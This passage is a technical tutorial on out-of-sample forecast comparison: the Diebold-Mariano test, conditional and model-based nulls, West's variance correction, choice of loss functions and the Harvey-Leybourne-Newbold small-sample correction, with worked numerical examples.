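# Comparing forecasting models out of sample: tests of equal accuracy and encompassing

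## What an out-of-sample forecast comparison measures

To compare forecasts out of sample, an analyst scores two sets of forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation, an exchange rate or the volatility of a stock, against what happened and compares the average scores. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, imagines two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters, with an average squared error of 1.80, and one extracted from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds, with an average of 1.92. The survey has the lower average, but even if the two forecasts were equally good in the long run, one would nearly always come out ahead over a finite set of outcomes. The analyst needs to know whether a gap of 0.12 is larger than luck would usually produce.

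Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed what became the standard test of equal forecast accuracy. It works with almost any scoring rule, including asymmetric ones, and with forecast errors that are biased, correlated over time or far from normally distributed.

### Why the scores come from new data

Fitting a model means choosing parameter values that make its errors small on past data, so those errors are a poor guide to the errors it will make later. A model with as many parameters as data points can often match every point exactly and still forecast badly. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives the usual remedy, which is to split the data, estimate the model on one part, and measure its accuracy on the other.

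The analyst wants to know how accurate future forecasts will be, which nobody can observe yet. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, describe a substitute, the "pseudo-out-of-sample" exercise. The analyst picks a past date, forecasts using only what was known then, moves the date forward and repeats. The average score over all those dates estimates the expected score of a future forecast.

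Leakage, in which information from the test period slips into training, can easily spoil an out-of-sample comparison. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) warn about it in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, and in the journal version they show how much it can distort results. They simulated a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise, so no forecast can beat repeating the last value. Over 1,000 test steps, that naive forecast had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.46. A method that splits the series into slow and fast components and forecasts each scored 5.65. When they ran the splitting step once over the whole series, including the test period, the same method scored 3.12 and appeared to beat the naive forecast.

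Diebold himself doubts that holding data back is the right way to choose between models. He would fit both models to the full sample and compare them with criteria that penalise extra parameters, since discarding data reduces precision. He reserves out-of-sample comparison for evaluating forecasts themselves, many of which come from surveys or markets and have no model to refit, and for learning how well different methods did in the past.

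### One exercise, step by step

*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) is a small example. It compares machine-learning forecasts of the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars with the naive no-change forecast. The analyst fits the model on all data up to some date, the forecast origin, and forecasts the rate $h$ periods later, where $h$ is the horizon (here one period). Once the outcome is known, the analyst computes the loss (the penalty for that one forecast), adds the outcome to the training data, refits the model and forecasts again. The 18 outcomes forecast this way make up the evaluation sample, whose length is $T = 18$.

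Suppose that in one round the outcome is 2.0, forecast 1 was 1.0 and forecast 2 was 2.5. With squared error as the loss, the loss is 1.00 for forecast 1 and 0.25 for forecast 2. The loss difference is always the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2. Here it is 0.75, and a positive value favours forecast 2. The tests use only the series of $T$ such differences or, for some tests, the two series of forecast errors used to compute them.

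### Training windows and folds

The exchange-rate study lets its training data grow with every round. There are two other common choices. Take 100 observations, with the first 60 set aside for initial training, and one-step forecasts of the remaining 40:

| Window | Training data for the forecast of observation 61 | of observation 62 | of observation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1–60 | 1–60 | 1–60 |
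| Rolling | 1–60 | 2–61 | 40–99 |
| Expanding (recursive) | 1–60 | 1–61 | 1–99 |

With a fixed window, the analyst estimates the parameters once but still gives the model the latest values as inputs. A rolling window drops the oldest observation whenever a new one enters, which helps if old data reflect conditions that no longer hold. An expanding window adds new observations and keeps all the old ones. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts, reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially when the series are short.

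Where to first split the data into training and evaluation periods is mostly a matter of judgement. A later split improves the parameter estimates but leaves less data for estimating accuracy. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature, and the ratio of evaluation data to initial training data in the published studies they found ranged from 0.05 to 10.

Refitting a large model at every observation takes a lot of computation, so many studies refit at intervals, often once a year. Each block of outcomes between refits is called a fold, and the whole procedure is called a walk-forward evaluation. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which forecasts a panel of investment series, trains on five years and tests on the next, then shifts both by a year, giving ten folds with test years from 2015 to 2024. *Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics*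 (2026) uses expanding folds. It trains on all completed earlier years and tests on the following year, leaving out the first test day as a buffer.

In ordinary cross-validation, the analyst assigns observations to folds at random rather than in time order, so a model may train on data from after its test period. Hewamalage and co-authors accept this for short, stable series, provided that the model uses only a fixed number of past values and its errors are uncorrelated.

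A single pass through the data can produce forecasts at several horizons, but it produces fewer at longer ones. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) trains on Japanese mortality data from 1975 to 2013, then extends the window a year at a time until the data end in 2023. For each series, it obtains ten one-year-ahead forecasts, nine two-year-ahead forecasts, and so on down to a single ten-year-ahead forecast. That single forecast gives only one loss difference for each series, which is not enough to estimate how much such differences vary.

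### Choosing the loss

An error of 4 counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1 under squared error, but only four times as much under absolute error, so the choice between the two measures can reverse a ranking. For example, if forecast 1 misses by 2 and 2 while forecast 2 misses by 0 and 3, forecast 1 has the lower average squared error (4 against 4.5) but forecast 2 has the lower average absolute error (1.5 against 2).

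Volatility needs more care, because nobody observes it. Analysts score a forecast of a stock's variance against a stand-in such as the day's squared return, which is right on average but very noisy. Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which losses still rank forecasts correctly, on average, despite the noise. Absolute error fails badly. Scored against squared returns, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is less than half the true variance. Squared error passes, and so does a loss called QLIKE. For a variance forecast $h_t$ (not to be confused with the horizon $h$) and a measured variance $v_t$,

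$$\text{QLIKE} = \frac{v_t}{h_t} - \log\frac{v_t}{h_t} - 1 .$$

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, and it is zero when the two are equal. It penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. If the measured variance is 1, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.307 and a forecast of 2 has a loss of 0.193. Squared error ranks these forecasts in the opposite order, with losses of 0.25 and 1.

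Patton found a reversal of this kind in real data. He compared two variance forecasts for IBM stock across 2,500 trading days. One was a plain 60-day average of squared returns, and the other was RiskMetrics, an industry formula that gives recent days more weight. The plain average had the lower squared error, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. RiskMetrics had the lower QLIKE loss, and the gap was significant at the 5% level when variance was measured from intraday prices. Both losses rank a perfect forecast first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

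Some authors write QLIKE as $\log h_t + v_t/h_t$. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) points out that the two versions differ by a term that involves only the outcome, so every loss difference is the same in both. Percentage improvements, however, depend on the version. In the example just given, the second version gives losses of 1.307 and 1.193. The difference is still 0.114, but the improvement falls from 37% to 9%.

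### From loss differences to a test

Working with loss differences is useful because changes that affect both forecasts' losses equally cancel out. A crisis may raise both losses from around 2 to around 10, but if forecast 1's loss is higher by 1 in both calm and crisis periods, the difference stays at 1.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the analyst tries to reject. For a test of equal accuracy, *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) writes it as $E[d_t] = 0$, where $d_t$ is the difference between the two forecasts' losses. This means that neither forecast has a larger loss on average over the long run. An observed average difference of 0.10 doesn't contradict this by itself, just as 53 heads in 100 tosses doesn't show that a coin is unfair.

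The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true, of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Because the calculation assumes equal accuracy, the p-value is not the probability that the forecasts are equally accurate. Suppose the average loss difference is 0.10 and its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is 0.05. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the Diebold–Mariano (DM) test statistic, which is 2 here, and the p-value under the normal curve is about 0.046. An analyst working at the 5% level would narrowly reject equal accuracy.

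A test can err by rejecting a true null hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. Size is the rate at which it rejects a true null, and it should match the chosen level. If a researcher simulates 1,000 pairs of equally accurate forecasts and a 5% test rejects 120 times, its size is 12%, and its rejections are weaker evidence than the 5% level implies. Power is the rate at which a test rejects a false null, for a stated true difference. With a standard error of 0.05 and a true difference of 0.10, a 5% test has power of about 52%, so it misses the difference nearly half the time. Four times as many outcomes would halve the standard error and raise the power to about 98%.

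The comparison depends on a correct standard error, which is harder to estimate when loss differences are correlated over time. If forecast 1 tends to do badly for several periods in a row, each new period adds less information than an independent one would. The long-run variance accounts for this by adding twice the sum of the autocovariances, which measure how the series moves with its own past values, to the ordinary variance. If the variance is 1, the autocovariance between neighbouring periods is 0.4, and the autocovariances at longer lags are zero, the long-run variance is $1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.8$. With $T = 100$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{1.8/100} \approx 0.134$, whereas the ordinary variance would have given 0.10. An average loss difference of 0.20 then has a p-value of about 0.14 instead of 0.046.

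### Why longer horizons produce correlated losses

Forecasts more than one step ahead create this kind of correlation even when they are optimal. If a monthly series follows a random walk, the error of a three-month-ahead forecast made at the end of March is the sum of the April, May and June shocks. The error of the forecast made a month later is the sum of the May, June and July shocks. The two errors share two of their three shocks, so their correlation is 2/3. The correlation is 1/3 for forecasts made two months apart and zero for forecasts made three months apart. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, give the general rule that, under squared error, the errors of optimal $h$-step forecasts are correlated over at most $h - 1$ periods.

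Overlap between forecast periods also makes the loss differences correlated. In the simplest case, forecast 2 is always higher than forecast 1 by a constant $c$. If forecast 1's error is $e$, forecast 2's is $e - c$, and the difference in squared errors is $e^2 - (e-c)^2 = 2ce - c^2$. This is a linear function of $e$, so its correlations are again 2/3 and 1/3. The long-run variance is then $1 + 2(2/3 + 1/3) = 3$ times the ordinary variance. For a random walk, the multiple equals the forecast horizon $h$. Ten years of monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead therefore supply 120 loss differences, but these estimate the average only about as precisely as ten independent ones would.

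In practice the correlation can last longer than $h - 1$ periods, and it can appear even at a horizon of one. Coroneo and Iacone single out comparisons with naive benchmarks. One benchmark they use is a constant forecast of 2% for euro-area inflation, whose errors keep the same sign as long as inflation stays on one side of 2%.

### Two different questions

Besides asking whether two forecasts are equally accurate on average, an analyst may ask whether one adds information to the other. It can do so even when their average accuracy is identical.

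Take two unbiased forecasts, each with a mean squared error of 1, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their expected loss difference is zero, so the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true, and no amount of data would show either to be better. Now average them. The error of the average is $(e_1 + e_2)/2$, and its mean squared error is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.75 .$$

The average of the two forecasts beats both by a quarter because their errors partly differ and some of them cancel. The gain would vanish only if the errors had a correlation of 1. An analyst who treated equally accurate forecasts as interchangeable and dropped one would lose that improvement.

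*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces a very similar example, the 1969 table by Bates and Granger that launched research on combining forecasts. Two sets of monthly forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had a mean squared error of 150. If the errors average zero, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two sets of errors.

Forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 if the best combination of the two gives forecast 2 no weight. A more accurate forecast may or may not encompass a less accurate one. Suppose forecast 1 has a mean squared error of 1 and forecast 2 has a mean squared error of 2. If their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average has a mean squared error of $(1 + 2)/4 = 0.75$, which is lower than that of forecast 1 alone, so forecast 1 doesn't encompass forecast 2. Now suppose instead that forecast 2 is forecast 1 plus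 random noise of variance 1. Its mean squared error is still 2, but giving it a weight $w$ in the combination produces a mean squared error of $1 + w^2$. This is smallest when $w$ is zero, so forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2.

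## Deciding what is claimed to be equal: forecasts, methods or models

Suppose a researcher refits two inflation models every month, records their forecasts and computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic. A small p-value is evidence against equal accuracy, but the researcher still has to say whether the hypothesis is about the two series of forecasts, the two procedures that produced them, or the two models with their parameters at their true values. Equal accuracy can hold for one of these pairs and not another, and the same statistic may need a different standard error or different critical values for each.

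### Three null hypotheses

Diebold and Mariano take the forecasts as given. If $f_{1,t}$ and $f_{2,t}$ are two forecasts of the outcome $y_t$, and $L$ is the loss, their null hypothesis is

$$E[L(y_t, f_{1,t}) - L(y_t, f_{2,t})] = 0 .$$

The analyst doesn't need to know where the forecasts came from. Diebold assumes only that the loss differences have a constant mean, a finite variance, and autocovariances that depend only on how far apart two periods are. An analyst can check this roughly by plotting the differences and looking for trends and breaks. Rejecting the null supports the claim that one source's forecasts had a lower expected loss, but it doesn't show why. The advantage might come from a better model, more data or good judgement.

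Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, compare forecasting methods. A method includes the model, the procedure for estimating its parameters and the length of the training window. Write $\hat\beta_{1,t}$ and $\hat\beta_{2,t}$ for the parameter estimates available at date $t$. The null hypothesis is then

$$E[L(y_{t+1}, f_1(\hat\beta_{1,t})) - L(y_{t+1}, f_2(\hat\beta_{2,t}))] = 0 .$$

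The comparison includes errors in the estimates. Giacomini and White keep these errors from disappearing as the data accumulate by requiring a training window of bounded length, which rules out expanding windows. Rejecting this null supports choosing one method over the other, at that window length, for as long as conditions stay similar.

West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference About Predictive Ability*, compares models at their true parameter values, $\beta_1^*$ and $\beta_2^*$:

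$$E[L(y_{t+1}, f_1(\beta_1^*)) - L(y_{t+1}, f_2(\beta_2^*))] = 0 .$$

If a model only approximates reality, its "true" parameter values are the ones its estimates would approach with unlimited training data. Rejecting the null that two models are equally accurate at these values supports a claim about the models themselves, for example that a model with unemployment describes inflation better than one with oil prices. It doesn't show that the better model will forecast better when someone has to estimate it from twenty years of data.

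### An effect too costly to estimate

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (McCracken, 2019) uses a simple setting to show how comparing methods can give a different result from comparing models. The outcome is a constant $\mu$ plus independent noise with variance 1. Model 1 always forecasts zero. Model 2 forecasts the mean, estimated from the last $R = 100$ observations.

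Let $\mu = 0.05$. At the true parameter value, model 2 has an expected squared error of 1 and model 1 has $1 + 0.05^2 = 1.0025$, so model 2 is better. But if model 2 estimates the mean from 100 observations, the estimate has a variance of $1/100$, which raises the model's expected squared error to 1.01. With a 100-observation window, zero is therefore the better forecast, even though the mean isn't zero.

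If $\mu = 0.1$, both methods have an expected squared error of 1.01, so the null hypothesis of equal methods is exactly true, while the null hypothesis of equal models is false. The two methods tie when $\mu$ equals the standard deviation of the noise divided by $\sqrt{R}$. With a window of 400 observations they would tie at $\mu = 0.05$, so a longer window can change which method is better without any change in the models.

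Clark and McCracken show how much this matters in a more realistic simulation. They generated data resembling changes in US inflation and compared a model using only past inflation with one that adds an index of economic activity. With 100 training and 100 evaluation observations, they set the index's coefficient at about 0.12, where the benefit of including the index just offsets the added error from estimating its coefficient. A one-sided test at the 10% level rejected in 28.7% of the simulations with critical values for equally accurate models, and in 10.0% with critical values for equally accurate methods. The extra rejections are correct about the models, since the index does help to predict inflation, but a forecaster who switched to the larger model because of them would gain nothing on average.

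In both examples the smaller model is a special case of the larger one. If the extra coefficient were zero, the two forecasts would be identical at the true parameters and the loss difference would have no variance. Such comparisons therefore need their own tests.

### West's variance

To test a claim about models, the analyst has to use forecasts from estimated parameters to learn about forecasts from true ones. An error in the estimates can push many losses in the same direction, so it doesn't average out as ordinary forecast errors do. West worked out how much uncertainty this adds. As Clark and McCracken set out his result, the variance of the average loss difference has three parts:

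- the long-run variance of the loss differences at the true parameters;
- the variance that comes from estimating the parameters;
- the covariance between these two sources of error.

The last two parts depend on how sensitive the expected loss difference is to small changes in the parameters. They also carry weights that depend on the training window and on the ratio of evaluation observations, $T$, to initial training observations, $R$. West's formulas give these weights:

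| Window | Estimation weight, $T/R = 0.1$ | Covariance weight, $T/R = 0.1$ | Estimation weight, $T/R = 1$ | Covariance weight, $T/R = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.100 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Rolling | 0.097 | 0.050 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Expanding | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.614 | 0.307 |

Estimation error therefore drops out when the evaluation sample is very short relative to the training sample. It also drops out when the sensitivity is zero, as it is for non-nested models both fitted and scored by squared error. The true parameters minimise the expected squared error, so small changes around them make almost no difference to it. With expanding windows, the estimation and covariance parts sometimes cancel. In all these cases, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano standard error is also right for comparing models.

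The second case can fail when forecasts are scored by a different loss from the one used to train the model. Suppose the outcome has a standard normal distribution, and a model trained on squared error forecasts its mean, which is zero. The user's loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high. If the estimated mean is 0.1 too high, the expected loss falls by about 0.038. If it is 0.1 too low, the expected loss rises by about 0.042. Under squared error, either mistake would raise the expected loss by 0.01. One model can therefore look better than another because its estimation error happened to be in the direction that the user's loss penalizes less.

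*Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts* (Quaini, 2026) proposes a correction for this problem. It uses the training objective to build a term that cancels the leading effect of estimation error, and subtracts this term from each loss difference. In simulations with neural networks and the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero), the correction greatly reduced false rejections. Bootstrapping the uncorrected loss differences (resampling them to obtain critical values) did not. With neural networks, however, the corrected test had less power than the uncorrected one to detect some large differences.

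Matching the two losses isn't always enough for machine learning. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (Escanciano and Parra, 2024) studies the case of very many predictors. In an ordinary regression with a few parameters, estimation error raises the expected squared error by an amount proportional to $1/R$, which shrinks much faster than the standard error of the average loss. With the lasso, this extra loss may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{R}$. If $T$ and $R$ grow together, it then never becomes small relative to the standard error, and it grows with the number of predictors. The problem is milder when only a few predictors matter. The paper recommends making the evaluation sample smaller than the training sample, instead of using the common equal split. For an analyst comparing methods, the extra loss is not a bias, because it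 is part of the method's performance.

West's correction also requires the analyst to know the model, the estimator and the amount of training data, which commercial and survey forecasters rarely disclose. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, avoid this requirement by averaging the loss differences within each of many short stretches of the evaluation sample and testing the largest average. Each stretch is short relative to the training data, so estimation error has little effect on its average. The test can also detect changes in relative accuracy over time.

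### When the test of methods fails

Giacomini and White allowed the bounded training window to be either rolling or fixed, with the fixed window used only once. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to their result in which the null hypothesis is true, yet the test statistic grows without limit as the evaluation sample gets longer, so the test is eventually certain to reject.

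His 2019 paper explains why, using the zero forecast and the estimated mean with a fixed window. Let $\bar y$ be the average of the $R$ training observations. Given that average, the expected loss difference is

$$\mu^2 - (\bar y - \mu)^2 .$$

The expected loss difference is zero when $\mu^2 = 1/R$, if we average over all the training samples that the analyst might have drawn. But the analyst draws only one training sample and uses its average, $\bar y$, for every forecast. If $R = 100$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\bar y = 0.05$, the expected loss difference is $0.01 - 0.0025 = 0.0075$ in every period. The standard deviation of a single loss difference is about 0.1, so the test statistic will be around 2.4 after 1,000 forecasts and 7.5 after 10,000. If $\bar y$ were 0.25 instead, the expected difference would be $-0.0125$, and the test would eventually favour the other method.

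More evaluation data cannot help, because every forecast shares the same error from training. The autocovariances of the loss differences stay at the same positive value however far apart the periods are. The loss differences still satisfy Diebold's assumption, since their mean is constant and their autocovariances don't vary over time. McCracken concludes that the assumption isn't sufficient and that the dependence between distant periods must also die out.

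A researcher with a fixed window can still take the forecasts as given and test whether this trained model beats the zero forecast. That test works in the example because the loss differences are independent once the training sample is given. The result applies to that trained model, not to the method that produced it.

A rolling window avoids the divergence because the training errors keep changing. But neighbouring windows share most of their observations, so even one-step loss differences can be correlated over as many as $R - 1$ periods. With a window of 100 months, the standard error may have to account for 99 lags.

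### Can today's information predict tomorrow's winner?

Two methods can be equally accurate on average and still differ predictably at particular times. Suppose the loss difference, method 1's loss minus method 2's, averages $-0.1$ in expansions, which make up 80% of months, and $+0.4$ in recessions, which make up the rest. The overall average is zero, but a forecaster who can tell which state the economy is in could use method 1 in expansions and method 2 in recessions. This would lower the average monthly loss by 0.08 compared with using either method all the time.

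Giacomini and White's conditional null hypothesis rules out any such pattern. With $d_{t+1}$ for the loss difference between the two methods and $\mathcal F_t$ for everything the forecaster knows at date $t$, it is

$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal F_t] = 0 \quad \text{for every } t .$$

In their working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) explain how to test whether two methods are equally accurate given the information available at the forecast date. The analyst chooses a few variables known at date $t$, such as a constant, the latest loss difference and a business-cycle indicator. For one-step forecasts, the analyst regresses the next loss difference on these variables and tests whether all the coefficients are zero. If the test rejects, the analyst can use the fitted regression to choose the method with the lower predicted loss. With only a constant in the regression, the test reduces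 to one of equal average accuracy. Omitting a relevant variable can cause the test to miss a predictable difference in accuracy, while adding irrelevant ones reduces power.

Giacomini and White applied the test to three methods of condensing 146 US economic series into a forecast. For four price indexes, the methods did no better than a simple regression of each index on its own past. For four measures of real activity, such as output, Giacomini and White preferred Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards values chosen in advance.

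The conditional null is much narrower than it may seem. Under squared error, the loss difference between forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ is

$$(y - f_1)^2 - (y - f_2)^2 = (f_2 - f_1)(2y - f_1 - f_2) .$$

Unless two forecasts are identical, the expected difference between their squared errors, given today's information, is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, uses inflation forecasts from three banks to illustrate how unlikely this is. For Morgan Stanley to tie with J.P. Morgan, expected inflation must be the midpoint of their forecasts every month. For it to tie with Goldman Sachs as well, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs must always publish the same number.

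Few analysts would have believed the null, so a rejection is useful mainly for the pattern it reveals. Failing to reject is weak evidence that no pattern exists. In simulations where the forecaster used a different window length from the one for which the null was true, McCracken found power generally well below 25%, except with 1,000 evaluation observations.

### Diebold's objection to comparing models this way

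Diebold argues that researchers have misused his test by applying it to models, although he concedes that the original paper's closing remarks encouraged them. He prefers to compare models on the full sample, partly because of the classical result that no test is more powerful than the full-sample F-test when two linear regressions with normal errors are nested and the larger is correct.

With many candidate models, Diebold recommends information criteria. For a model with $k$ parameters and $N$ observations, the Akaike criterion (AIC) multiplies the in-sample mean squared error by $e^{2k/N}$ and the Schwarz criterion (SIC) multiplies it by $N^{k/N}$. If $N = 100$, five extra parameters must reduce the in-sample mean squared error by at least 9.5% for AIC to select the larger model, and by 20.6% for SIC. Diebold accepts that out-of-sample selection will also find the true model if it is among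 the candidates and the data are unlimited, but SIC will do the same while using all the data, and it is easier to compute. Out-of-sample work also lets researchers try several dates for splitting the sample and report the most favourable.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that trying many models is less likely to produce a spurious result in out-of-sample tests than in in-sample tests. They consider an outcome that is pure noise with variance 1, so that zero is the best forecast. A regression on $k$ irrelevant predictors lowers the sum of squared errors by $k$ on average in the data used to fit it. In a new sample, estimation error raises the sum by $k$ on average, which puts the larger model at a disadvantage.

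In a simulation with 50 observations, a model counted as a winner if it reduced the sum of squared errors by at least 9.49, the 5% critical value for four predictors. In sample, a single model with four irrelevant predictors has a 5% chance of winning. Out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 four-predictor models from a pool of 20 predictors to have the same chance of finding a winner.

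This protection is limited because a computer can fit 4,845 small regressions very quickly, and because the handicap shrinks if the analyst adjusts the test in favor of larger models to offset their complexity. Hansen and Timmermann agree that out-of-sample tests have little power to detect whether a model's extra coefficients differ from zero. They report that searching over split dates can more than quadruple the false rejection rate of a 5% test, and they recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

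Much of the disagreement disappears once the analyst has chosen a null hypothesis. For a claim about models at their true parameters, Diebold's case is strong, and Giacomini and White accept that holding back data then loses information. For a claim about which method to use next month, an out-of-sample exercise directly measures how much accuracy is lost by estimating parameters. It also works for methods that lack the likelihood or clear parameter count that information criteria need. Diebold's position softened slightly between versions of his paper. In 2012 he wrote that such exercises "may be useful" for learning about past performance, and in the published 2015 version he called them useful for certain tasks, above all for studying particular historical episodes.

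### The loss is part of the hypothesis

All these null hypotheses contain the loss $L$, so two forecasts can be equally accurate under one loss and unequal under another. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) warns that comparisons can badly mislead when the loss doesn't match what the forecaster was trying to predict. Suppose that an outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. Its mean, 4, is the best forecast under squared error, and its median, 0, is the best under absolute error. A forecast of 4 has an expected squared error of 24, against 40 for a forecast of 0, but its expected absolute error is 4.8, against 4 for a forecast of 0.

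Agreeing to forecast the mean doesn't settle the choice either, as the conflict between squared error and QLIKE showed. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) points out that infinitely many losses reward an accurate forecast of the mean. One of them is the Poisson loss, often used for counts, which is $f - y\log f$ for a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$. Imagine two shops with expected daily sales of 1 and 10 units. Forecaster 1 predicts 2 and 10, and forecaster 2 predicts 1 and 12. The table gives each forecaster's expected loss above that of a perfect forecast of the mean, averaged over the two shops:

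| Loss | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.50 | 2.00 | Forecaster 1 |
| Poisson loss | 0.153 | 0.088 | Forecaster 2 |

Poisson loss is more forgiving than squared error at the busy shop, where two units are a smaller share of the total.

According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), all losses suited to the same target rank two forecasts the same way if both forecasts are correct given the information behind them and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Real forecasts rarely meet those conditions, so the analyst should choose the loss before seeing the results, based on how much harm different errors would do to the user. Where possible, the loss should also be the one used to train the models, because this removes the leading effect of estimation error from a comparison of non-nested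 models.

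## Computing the test of equal accuracy from loss differences

The calculation starts from a table with one row per outcome. The analyst lines up the forecasts by the date of the outcome, not the date of the forecast, so that each row holds two forecasts of the same quantity. With squared error as the loss, three invented rows might look like this:

| Outcome | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss difference |
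|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.8 |
| 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 1.80 | 2.15 | 1.15 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | −0.3 |

Suppose that the forecasts are two steps ahead ($h = 2$) and that nine more rows bring the evaluation sample to $T = 12$. The full series of loss differences is

$$0.8,\ 0.5,\ -0.3,\ 0.6,\ 1.1,\ 0.2,\ -0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.9,\ -0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.7 .$$

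Forecast 2 has the smaller loss in nine of the twelve periods.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

With $\bar d$ for the mean loss difference, the DM statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 / T}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

Here $\hat\omega^2$ is the estimated long-run variance, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the loss differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is their autocovariance at lag $j$:

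$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t - \bar d)(d_{t-j} - \bar d) .$$

Diebold and Mariano stop the sum of autocovariances at lag $h-1$, the longest lag at which the errors of optimal $h$-step forecasts can be correlated. For one-step forecasts the sum has no terms, so the long-run variance is the variance of the loss differences.

For the twelve values, the calculation goes as follows:

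1. The values add up to 4.2, so the mean is $4.2/12 = 0.35$.
2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2.99, so the variance is $2.99/12 = 0.249$.
3. Multiplying each deviation by the one before it gives eleven products, which add up to −0.2475. The lag-1 autocovariance is $-0.2475/12 = -0.021$.
4. The long-run variance is $0.249 - 2 \times 0.021 = 0.208$, after rounding.
5. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{0.208/12} = 0.132$.
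6. The DM statistic is $0.35/0.132$, which is 2.66 before the inputs are rounded.

Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. The two-sided p-value for 2.66 is about 0.008.

Diebold points out that regression software can also compute the test statistic. The analyst regresses the loss difference on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. The estimated constant is the mean loss difference, and its t-statistic is the DM statistic if the software uses the same variance formula.

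### The small-sample correction

Twelve observations are too few to rely on a large-sample approximation. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, introduced the correction that most applied papers now use. It multiplies the DM statistic by a factor smaller than one,

$$DM^{*} = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}} ,$$

and takes the p-value from Student's t distribution with $T - 1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

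The factor corrects a bias in the variance estimate, which is easiest to see when the loss differences are uncorrelated with variance $\sigma^2$. The sample mean lies closer to the data than the true mean does, so $\hat\gamma_0$ is too small on average: its expected value is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/T)$. The true autocovariances are zero, but deviations from the sample mean must add up to zero, so a positive deviation has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere. This makes the expected value of $\hat\gamma_j$ slightly negative, at $-\sigma^2(T-j)/T^2$. Adding the pieces gives

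$$E[\hat\omega^2] = \sigma^2\left[1 - \frac{1}{T} - 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\frac{T-j}{T^2}\right] = \sigma^2 \times \frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T} .$$

The fraction on the right is the one under the square root in the correction. When the loss differences are correlated, the correction is only approximate.

In the example the fraction is $(12 + 1 - 4 + 2/12)/12 = 0.764$, so the variance estimate would be about 24% too low on average. The factor is $\sqrt{0.764} = 0.874$, and the corrected statistic is $2.66 \times 0.874 = 2.32$. Its p-value is 0.020 under the normal distribution and 0.040 under the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but the p-value is five times the original.

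The factor reduces the statistic more when $T$ is small and $h$ is large. It is 0.99 with 200 outcomes and $h = 2$, which barely changes the statistic, but 0.52 with 24 outcomes and $h = 12$, which cuts the statistic nearly in half.

The correction factor applies only to the variance formula above, which gives every included autocovariance full weight. Many programs instead use a Newey–West estimate, which gives longer lags less weight. With one lag, a common version halves the weight on the autocovariance, which changes the uncorrected statistic in the example from 2.66 to 2.54. Doan states in *DMARIANO*, a support thread for the statistics package RATS, that the correction is strictly for the equal-weight version.

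### One-step forecasts and the ordinary t-test

When $h = 1$, the correction factor is $\sqrt{(T-1)/T}$, and the corrected statistic simplifies to

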